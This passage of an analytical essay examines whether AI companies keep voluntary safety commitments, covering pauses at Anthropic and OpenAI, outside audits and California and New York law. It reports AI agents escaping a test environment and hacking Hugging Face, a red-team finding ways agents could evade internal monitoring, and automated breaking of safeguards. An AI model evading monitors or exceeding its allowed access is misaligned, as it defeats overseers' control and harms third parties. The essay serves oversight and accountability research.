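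The spread of safety frameworks offers some support for this. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months of Anthropic's, and Anthropic believes its example encouraged them. But by the same reasoning, a leading company that withdraws a promise makes it easier for others to withdraw theirs. Amodei's argument would be stronger if he could name a costly practice that rivals adopted because of Anthropic and kept after Anthropic relaxed its own version.

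### Goals with dates

Anthropic has replaced some of its firm promises with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals that it describes as public but not binding. The roadmap records every change, and Anthropic's *Previous goals* preserves the original wording of old goals. The table shows some of the results as of 19 October 2026.

| Goal | Target date | What Anthropic recorded |
|---|---|---|
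| Start ambitious security research projects | 1 April 2026 | Completed, announced on 2 April |
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Completed on 29 March; no new goal followed |
| Assess the cost of an extremely secure research environment | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Check Claude's training and behaviour against its published principles | 1 October 2026 | Partly achieved, then retired |
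| Find ways past its own safeguards as well as outside testers can | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October 2026 |
| Strengthen security throughout the company | 1 July 2027 | Still open |

The fifth goal is the easiest to assess because Anthropic specified a comparison in advance. It had been paying outsiders to find ways past its safeguards against biological weapons. It then gave an automated system the same eight questions and tested the system against three generations of the safeguards. The system beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and safeguard generation, and matched it in the other.

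The fourth goal shows how a company can drop a promise it has only partly kept. Anthropic had said it would thoroughly challenge its own evidence that Claude was safe. By October it had done some of this, "though not as extensively as we had intended". It had also checked a sample of its training data, found nothing its existing reviews had missed, and stopped doing this check routinely. Stopping may have been sensible, and the company was open about it, whereas Finnair replaced its emissions target without mentioning the old one.

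This record makes it harder for Anthropic to change its goals unnoticed, because anyone can compare the old wording with the new. But Anthropic grades itself, and none of these goals would make it hold back a profitable model. The roadmap is therefore good evidence of whether the company carries out planned safety work, but not of what it would do if safety required it to lose customers.

### OpenAI holds back Astra

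In early June 2026, Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of a pause, while OpenAI argued that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must decide the rules for AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)), but OpenAI slowed down unilaterally about two months later.

On 7 August OpenAI concluded it could not rule out that Astra, then in development, had reached "Critical", the top level for cyberattack ability in its Preparedness Framework. It had rated earlier models, such as GPT-5.6-Sol, only "High". OpenAI said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

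Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had halted reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. OpenAI had also stopped much other work on Astra until it could move that work to more secure systems. It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

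A company that must use an extra fifth of its computing power to monitor a model has less left for training and customers. The delay was fairly short, though, since by October AFP was reporting that an outside engineer had used GPT-6 Astra to decode a letter from 1809.

### Anthropic pauses without having promised to

Anthropic at first set itself apart from OpenAI by saying that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks (Fortune, 2026).

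Anthropic has also restricted access to its Mythos-class models. Its November 2026 announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, described two versions of the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had taken a larger step, delaying pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced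 models, but the passage of the essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) concerns only pretraining. Customers would not notice a delay to pretraining until the next model arrived late.

Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety and security, on top of dozens it had already moved. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It would also wait 14 days before using a new model for research on improving later ones. In the same essay, Amodei proposed a legal wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for much stronger models. The gap between the two waits suggests that a company will accept a much longer delay if its rivals have to do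 the same.

Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up half of it. Yet the company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Investors had marked down firms that announced costly emissions targets, so in this case they may have expected the delay to cost little, or they may have valued the lower risk. One day's trading in a newly listed company is not enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

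The pause weakens Anthropic's February argument that it could not promise to stop alone, since it has now stopped something alone twice. It does not refute the argument, because a company can more easily accept a six-week delay that it controls than a halt that must last until it solves a problem that may be unsolvable.

### Threshold, incident or pressure?

Several things besides a written promise could have caused these pauses. Both companies disclosed security incidents involving their models in July 2026. On 28 July, more than 1,100 AI company employees published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to headlines collected by The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter. Both companies were also reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, which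 gave them reasons both to look responsible and to keep releasing models.

| Decision | Did the company's own policy require it? | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI slows Astra | Yes, according to OpenAI | July incidents, employee letter |
| OpenAI halts some training for two weeks | Perhaps for Astra, less clearly for other models | July incidents |
| Anthropic pauses training in the summer | Apparently not | July incidents, OpenAI's example |
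| Anthropic restricts Mythos | Partly for biology, not for cyberattacks | Concern about misuse, limited computing power |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | No | Expected AI progress, public criticism, share sale |

In its August statement, OpenAI cited both the July incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons for acting. But it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction" to the incident, and pointed out that its framework had committed it to pausing once a model reached the threshold (Fortune (2026)).

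The timing and scope of OpenAI's restrictions help to separate the effect of the incident from that of the "Critical" threshold. Immediately after the incident, before reaching any conclusion about Astra, OpenAI halted some uses of its advanced models in research. It also applied its new monitoring to training and testing with tools for every model at least as capable as Sol, which it had rated only "High". The incident explains these broad measures better than the threshold does. On 7 August, once OpenAI had decided that Astra might be over the threshold, it began monitoring every use of Astra with tools and imposed its strictest security on work with the model. The threshold more likely prompted these rules, because OpenAI introduced the monitoring when it made that decision and applied it specifically to Astra.

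Anthropic is a rough comparison. Its July 2026 policy has thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, sabotage by misaligned models and automated research, but none for cyberattacks, and by then it had dropped its general promise to pause. It still stopped some training after its own incidents. So a company can pause after a serious incident without a written cyber threshold, and OpenAI might have halted some training without one. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it covers only two companies and one may have influenced the other.

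An earlier case is better evidence that thresholds matter. In June 2026, OpenAI tightened its controls as its models neared the top level for biology, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*. The July incidents and the employee letter can't explain that decision, because they came later. But tighter controls usually cost less than stopping a training run, so the case is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do when keeping a promise is expensive. A framework can also have an effect before anyone invokes a threshold, because it requires the company to run tests. Without them, OpenAI might not have known that Astra was unusually dangerous.

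The restrictions on Mythos cover biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's policy requires strong safeguards against help with biological weapons and allows exceptions for trusted users, which matches how it offers Mythos to biomedical researchers. No threshold in the policy requires the cybersecurity restrictions. Anthropic may have imposed them simply because the danger was obvious, but limited access can also help a company that is short of computing power or wants to make its best model harder for rivals to copy. If Anthropic opened Mythos to everyone soon after a competitor released something similar, that would suggest commercial motives. Safety would be the better explanation if Anthropic did so only after its safeguards had passed a test it had announced in advance.

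The November delay is the hardest to explain. Amodei said that no incident had caused it and that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard before training its next models. The timing suggests that Anthropic may have delayed because it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Early that month, the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and on 10 November the company stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Under the old policy, reaching a similar threshold would probably have required Anthropic to have stronger safeguards in place before it continued. The new policy allowed it to continue because it had neither a clear lead nor strong evidence that all its rivals were safe.

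The timing is also consistent with public pressure. A former employee, Jacob Coxon, had resigned over safety and spoke at the November protest. The Center for AI Safety's statement appeared 12 days before Amodei's essay. Rumours that Anthropic's models could defeat encryption had spread over the previous weekend. Gangwar reported that by 1 December the company had published a paper on the subject and said that it had no real-world consequences. But Anthropic had planned to start pretraining in November, so it may have decided on the delay before any of these November events. They might explain when Amodei announced the delay, but not why the company decided on it.

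Dated internal records could settle much of this. If minutes show that managers chose the delay after a test result and before the protests, the case that the threshold caused it is stronger. If engineers were already running late, the company may have given up little by delaying, and only the original schedule would show that. An outside evaluator with access to the minutes and the schedule could report the order of events without publishing secrets. Anthropic could also publish the standard its next model must meet before training starts in January. Outsiders could then see whether the company waits until it meets that standard or starts on the planned date anyway.

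## Does outside verification make firms keep their word?

Outside verification of a promise involves five steps, and it can fail at any of them even if nobody lies. Someone sets the standard, someone chooses and pays the examiner, the firm gives the examiner access, someone decides what to publish, and someone makes sure the firm fixes any problems the examiner found.

### How an unchanged firm gets a clean report

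Suppose an AI company promises to monitor the AI agents that work on its own computers, so that staff can stop any that try to break into other systems. The company monitors the agents that answer customers' questions but not the far more capable ones that help its researchers.

A company may be able to pass outside verification without changing what it does if the standard is loose. If it has promised only "appropriate monitoring", an examiner can truthfully report that monitoring exists and that managers consider it appropriate. The auditors who certified chemical plants under Responsible Care used a similarly loose standard, which may be why certification made no measurable difference.

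If the standard covers every agent, the company can choose a lenient examiner. For example, if one audit firm wants six weeks with the researchers' logs and another wants a two-day visit, the company can hire the second. That firm hopes to be hired again next year, so it has a reason to be lenient even without a bribe.

Even a rigorous examiner depends on the access a company gives. The company might demonstrate a system instead of handing over its logs, or agree on the dates of a visit in advance so that engineers can switch on extra monitoring that week. Social media companies mostly removed more hate speech during the European Commission's official tests than at other times.

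Even if the examiner discovers the unmonitored agents, the company may control what the public reads. It can publish a summary that accurately describes its monitors but leaves out the agents they don't cover.

Finally, the examiner may publish everything, and the company may accept the recommendation to monitor its research agents and promise a plan. A year later, another examiner confirms that the plan exists and closes the matter. Unless someone checks that the monitors exist, the second examiner will report no problems even though nobody is watching the agents.

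### Who pays the auditor

The best evidence on how to choose and pay outside examiners comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996 its High Court has required highly polluting factories to have private auditors measure their pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

The rules required auditors to have a science or engineering degree and to get a new certificate every two years, and barred them from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off any auditor who filed a false report. But factories often paid less for an audit than it cost to take the readings, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

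Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement on 473 factories over two years. They randomly assigned about half to the new system and left the rest under the old one, so selection cannot easily explain the results, whereas it can in most studies of voluntary programmes.

| | Old system | New system |
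|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Rechecks that auditors knew about | None | 20% of readings |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | Yes, in the second year |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | About 29% | About 5% |

Engineers from independent colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a few weeks of the audit, to establish the true levels. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for fine particles in smoke, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. The auditors had apparently invented figures low enough to pass but not so low that they would attract attention.

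Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported higher pollution at factories that did not choose or pay them. This suggests that much of the dishonesty came from letting factories choose and pay their auditors, rather than from the character of particular auditors. It also weakens Desai's case for accredited AI auditors, since Gujarat's auditors were already certified.

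Average pollution from the factories then fell by 0.21 standard deviations under the new system, a modest change relative to the usual variation between readings. The dirtiest factories made most of the reduction. They had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for the worst offenders. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of nearly one in ten of the factories.

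Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. If factories could still choose their auditors, for instance, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with rechecks. Some false reporting continued under the new system. Of the auditors' fine-particle readings, 39% were just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings.

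These audits were compulsory, and the state set the pollution limits. An AI company that hires an auditor to check its own promise faces no such limits or penalties unless someone adds them. The experiment is stronger evidence about how to get honest reports than about how companies that make voluntary promises would respond to them.

### A seal that attracted the wrong websites

Websites could choose to pay a certifier such as TRUSTe to check their privacy practices against its standards and let them display a privacy seal. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman compared certified and uncertified sites in a sample of more than 500,000 popular websites, using ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested sites for hazards such as spam and unwanted software. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of TRUSTe's certified sites as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others, so the seal should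 have made shoppers slightly more suspicious of a site.

Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* argues that lax checking attracts dubious sites to trust badges. A well-known shop gains little from a badge because its customers already trust it, whereas a dubious site gains a lot. Dubious sites would fail a careful check or stay away, but without one they have the strongest reason to apply. BBBOnline, a competing seal, had somewhat stricter requirements, and Edelman judged that it had some positive value.

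TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn a certificate and that every site that earned one had to change something first. Both sides could be right, because a programme can improve the sites that join and still attract sites that are worse than average. Edelman's comparison measures how useful the badge was to shoppers, but not how certified sites would have behaved without it. SiteAdvisor's ratings also covered different conduct from TRUSTe's privacy standards. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

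TRUSTe had told the public that it re-examined every certified site each year. In November 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped this check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. The company agreed to pay $200,000 and to stop misrepresenting its procedures. The case shows that a certifier can also break a public promise, and that years can pass before anyone with power over it acts, though it does not prove Edelman's statistics right. In Gujarat, by contrast, auditors knew from the start that someone would recheck a fifth of their readings.

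### What AI companies do with bad news

Stephen Casper and three co-authors searched the public record to find out what companies do with the results of outside tests of AI models. Harvard's Belfer Center published their paper, *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, in November 2026. They collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations, dating from March 2023 to August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings.

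Most of these findings did not call for a response from a particular company. The researchers kept 211 that involved a problem with an identifiable model or developer and could pose a credible hazard under AI companies' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk.

For each of the 179 findings, they looked for a "specific and proportionate" response. The company had to have made a particular change, such as altering the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access, documented it publicly, and explicitly linked it to the outside finding. A general statement that the company took the problem seriously would not count. Only 25 findings, or 14%, had such a response.

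Because the study requires companies to credit the finding, it can miss changes that the finding caused. Suppose a university team shows that a model helps users design a dangerous virus, and a month later the company announces stronger biology safeguards without mentioning the team. The study would record no response, even if the team's report was the only reason for the change. Companies may also keep quiet about a fix because describing it would help people get around it, or because they don't want to admit that the problem existed.

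The published findings may also be unrepresentative. Some evaluators test models before release and report privately to the company. If the company fixes a problem they found, they may never publish the finding, so a study of published reports could miss some of the cases in which verification worked best.

Companies may therefore have quietly addressed some of the 154 findings that have no documented response. To have dealt with a majority of all 179 findings, they would need to have addressed at least 65 of those 154, or 42%. That is possible, but nobody outside the companies can confirm it. The 25 documented responses may not be effects of verification either, since a company might have planned the same change already. Researchers could learn more by repeating the original tests on later models, although a problem might have disappeared for reasons other than verification.

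Governments did not make up for the companies' silence. The researchers found that 40 of the 211 findings had been used in policy in some way, but only one case involved binding action.

OpenAI did respond publicly to a later test. In October 2026 METR published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. Two researchers, one of them from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had spent three weeks looking for ways that an agent inside OpenAI could escape notice. They found several, and also learned that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the test began. OpenAI reported the same month that it now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The test probably contributed to this change, but the July security incident had given OpenAI another strong reason to extend its monitoring.

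### METR inside Anthropic

METR conducted its most detailed investigation of an AI company at Anthropic between August and October 2026. It wanted to measure how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, because the company's policy has a threshold for such acceleration. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

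METR did not always have such access at Anthropic. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the company's August report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review. It did not, and they changed no conclusions at its request. But if a company can veto reviews, readers see only the ones it allows and cannot tell how many it has stopped.

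METR controlled the methods and conclusions of the longer investigation. Anthropic could refuse requests for data and remove non-public information from the published text, but METR could disclose any refusal or removal and say whether the missing material mattered. METR did not ask for or receive access to the unreleased models (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models, mostly to analyse data. The money involved seems small, but METR also needs Anthropic's permission to return. An evaluator in that position could soften its criticism to keep its access, as an auditor in Gujarat might have done to keep a client. METR's public disagreement with Anthropic suggests that it did not do so here. METR had stressed in an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it did not claim to have audited anything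 or to provide meaningful oversight.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The published evidence does not settle whether the pace of progress had doubled. METR's main estimate, from an index of benchmark scores, was that progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the team concluded that the true figure was around two, partly because of evidence that readers cannot see.

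Anthropic said it redacted the details because they could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The reason is plausible, and a serious one for anyone worried about the speed of AI development. But it could justify redacting almost anything important in a study of research speed, and Anthropic alone decides when it applies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wanted fewer redactions but preferred the redacted report to none, and suggested that Congress demand the full version.

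The investigation also showed that Anthropic had been more confident in public than in private. The public version of its August risk report described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which the company considered more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

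METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. If no outsider had read both versions, the public would have known only the more confident one.

### Did the review make Anthropic admit it?

On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. This timing suggests that the review prompted the admission, but earlier documents make that less clear.

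Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that Anthropic had already stated in a filing that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation. To meet the threshold, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause. In August the company's private estimate was already close to twice that rate and its models were still improving, so it might have announced that autumn that it had met the threshold without METR's help.

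The wording of the announcement also suggests that METR's work did not prompt it. METR had measured past progress, whereas Anthropic said its statement was not based on what it had observed from current models. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, which gave it a legal reason not to understate a known risk.

METR could have influenced even the earlier filing. Its staff had been questioning Anthropic's researchers since August, and the company must have read the findings before publication to redact them. Once Anthropic knew that METR would publish an estimate of around two, it would have found "not yet" harder to defend. Most likely, the review affected when and how clearly Anthropic made the statement, but was not the only reason for it. The filing is weaker evidence that the review changed how the company developed its models.

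Two earlier episodes show a similar pattern. In May 2026 METR concluded that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey with loosely worded questions. METR then produced an *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* to account for changes the company planned to make. METR had also reviewed the February and March versions of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. Outside reviewers can evidently get a company to improve its written arguments, which costs much less than retraining a model or delaying its release.

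### When verification changes conduct

Honest reports changed conduct in Gujarat because they reached a regulator that could shut a factory down. The reports did not need to be public. By contrast, anyone can read METR's conclusions, but METR cannot make a company do anything. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, as saying that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". The tools she listed include a requirement to fix the faults testers find. The Belfer Center study also recommends formal procedures for response, repair and follow-up, modelled on those for food, drugs and finance.

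When no regulator enforces a promise, customers, investors and employees have to press the company to keep it. They need enough detail to tell a serious fault from a minor one and to see whether the company has fixed it. Redactions therefore do more harm when a voluntary promise is being verified than when a regulator inspects a company, because the regulator can read what is hidden from the public.

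Anthropic could reduce the damage by showing a second evaluator the same unredacted evidence and letting it publish only whether it agrees with METR. This would resemble the rechecks in Gujarat and need not reveal anything useful to competitors. It would work best if someone other than Anthropic chose the second evaluator.

Companies could also copy Gujarat's central fund. Rubio-Licht reports that in September 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release. It could charge every member a fee, assign evaluators at random and pay them a fixed rate. But the money in Gujarat came from outside the industry, and the state set the pollution limits. A body that the companies control might assign evaluators fairly and still give them a lenient standard. It would also have few evaluators to choose from, whereas 42 audit firms took part in the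 first year of the Gujarat experiment.

Elon Musk has proposed that leading AI companies, including Chinese ones, test each other's models. Competitors have the expertise, and they have less reason to flatter a company than an auditor who depends on its fees does. But they might exaggerate faults or agree to go easy on one another.

An honest examiner cannot make an undemanding promise legitimate, so the people the promise is meant to protect also need a standard they can challenge, and they need to see that bad findings lead to repairs. In a 2010 case, industry in Gujarat asked the High Court to abolish the audit requirement because the regulator was not acting on the reports. The court refused. The regulator thought the reports were too unreliable to use, so its staff reviewed most of them only as a formality.

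## What changes when the law stands behind a commitment?

A law can attach consequences to a promise when customers, investors and outside examiners cannot. A government can punish a firm for making a false promise, require it to publish a promise and keep it, or accept a voluntary code as one way to comply with a broader law.

### Punishing a false promise

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in American commerce. Under a policy the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted in 1983, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that a firm meant to deceive. If an AI company advertises that outsiders test every model before release, but they test only half, the FTC can bring a case even though no law required the tests.

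In 2011 the FTC alleged that Facebook had repeatedly broken its privacy promises, for instance by making public some information that users had marked private. Facebook paid no fine, but it accepted an order not to misrepresent its privacy practices. The FTC later alleged that the company had violated the order, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, so Facebook risked large fines for misrepresenting its privacy practices only after the order. The order still did not prevent the conduct that led to the second case.

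Courts also excuse boasts and aspirations that are too vague to be true or false, which lawyers call puffery. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive resigned in 2010 after breaching the company's ethics code, and shareholders argued that the code had misled them. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2017 because the code expressed aspirations and did not guarantee that everyone would live up to them. But in 2012 a judge let shareholders proceed with a case against the coal company Massey Energy, partly because it had boasted of specific accident rates. They had sued after an explosion at one of its mines killed 29 workers.

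Courts have disagreed about whether a company's aspirational statements can count as deceptive. A judge in Washington, DC, dismissed a claim that Coca-Cola had misled consumers about its environmental record, treating the company's statements as aspirations. In 2024 an appeals court revived the case, reasoning that such statements can still mislead people. Even so, a company takes less legal risk by promising "industry-leading safety" than by promising six weeks of outside testing. Deception law therefore makes precise promises more credible but also gives firms a reason not to make them.

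### California sues OpenAI

California has its own deception law, the Unfair Competition Law. In 2002 the state's supreme court let an activist sue Nike under it over the company's public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. Nike settled the following year for $1.5 million. The *California AG's Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* has since stated that the same law applies to AI companies.

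On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law over a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into another AI company, Hugging Face. According to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such experiments under strict control and constant oversight. Bonta alleges that the company missed signs of the escape for weeks, learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, and had not followed its own internal policies.

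Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified. It also pointed to the safeguards it had strengthened and the technical reports it had published since the attack.

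No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI may find it hard to dismiss "constant oversight" as puffery, because logs can show whether anyone was watching. It could more easily make that argument about "appropriate safeguards". The complaint also accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance by endangering other people's computer systems. That claim does not depend on any promise, so a win for California on nuisance alone would be little evidence of whether courts will enforce safety commitments.

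Florida sued OpenAI in June, alleging that the company marketed ChatGPT aggressively while concealing serious risks, according to Fortune (2026). The federal government seems less likely to act. Duball points out that when President Trump listed the agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC.

It is too early to measure what the California suit has changed. OpenAI extended its monitoring of training runs in October, after the state began investigating but before it sued. Either the attack or METR's tests could have prompted that decision without the investigation.

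### A law that makes companies keep their own frameworks

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, goes further than deception law because a company cannot avoid it by promising nothing. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. In the act's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature acknowledged that the main developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but said that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

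The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest duties apply to developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million. Each of these developers must:

- publish a safety framework and comply with it
- explain in the framework how it sets capability thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects model weights and manages the risks of using its own models internally
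- publish any material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days
- summarise its risk assessments, and the part outsiders played in them, whenever it releases a new frontier model
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury

The company also must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its framework, though the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. According to a California Legislature bill analysis, failing to follow the framework is a violation, and each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

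*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53's approach as trusting companies to design their own practices while giving the government power to verify their claims. This suits a field where companies have much of the expertise, and the reports give legislators evidence for later laws. But the law does not set a minimum level of safety. A company that promises ten tests must run them, but if it later decides six are enough, it can amend its framework and publish its reasons.

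In one of the earlier examples of the keep, break or rewrite model, the firm breaks its promise because breaking it has an expected cost of 20, against 25 for rewriting it and 40 for keeping it. If a law doubles the loss from a detected breach, the expected cost of breaking the promise rises to 40, so the firm rewrites it instead. The firm still does less than it first promised, but the public now learns this.

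Companies can also choose how much of their safety policy to put under the law. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Two months later, it withdrew its promise to pause. The law was already in force and did not prevent the withdrawal. Even if the promise had been in the compliance framework, Anthropic could have removed it by publishing the change and a justification.

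### The first dispute, and a hack that did not count

The first public dispute over SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. A watchdog group, the Midas Project, argued that OpenAI had not put in place the extra safeguards its framework required against deception and sabotage by such a model. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI denied breaking the law. The company said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one could not.

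OpenAI conceded that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous", and that it had no definitive way to measure how long a model could work independently. A lawyer at the advocacy group Encode replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The dispute shows that a company's own promise can be hard to enforce, because the company wrote the text, knows best what it meant, and can clarify it in the same document that announces the model. A regulator could interpret any ambiguity against the company, which would give companies a reason to write clearly.

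The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no public penalty under SB 53 seems to have followed by early December. The title page of Bonta's complaint against OpenAI cites the Unfair Competition Law and nuisance law, not SB 53. According to Duball, private plaintiffs in a class action over the Hugging Face attack cite SB 53 to argue that OpenAI cannot excuse itself by saying its agents acted on their own.

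California said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another category covers models that deceive their developers, but only if the deception materially increases the risk of catastrophe. A company could therefore lose control of hundreds of agents for days and have no duty under SB 53 to tell the state.

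Legislators had narrowed the bill before passing it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they limited some kinds of incident to those causing actual harm, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and exempted false statements made in good faith. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, by nomadsvagabonds, reports that legislators also removed compulsory outside audits, which would have started in 2030. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by technology companies.

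In August 2026, after the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). By then OpenAI had already suffered much of the harm from disclosing its own incident, and a stricter duty would make competitors disclose theirs too. It may also have hoped to appear cooperative to the officials investigating it.

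### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has similar duties to California's SB 53 and higher fines for repeat offenders. The table compares the two laws, using the text of SB 53, Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
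|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Revenue above which the main duties apply | $500 million | $500 million |
| Safety framework | Publish and follow | Publish |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Registration with the state | No | By 1 January 2027 |

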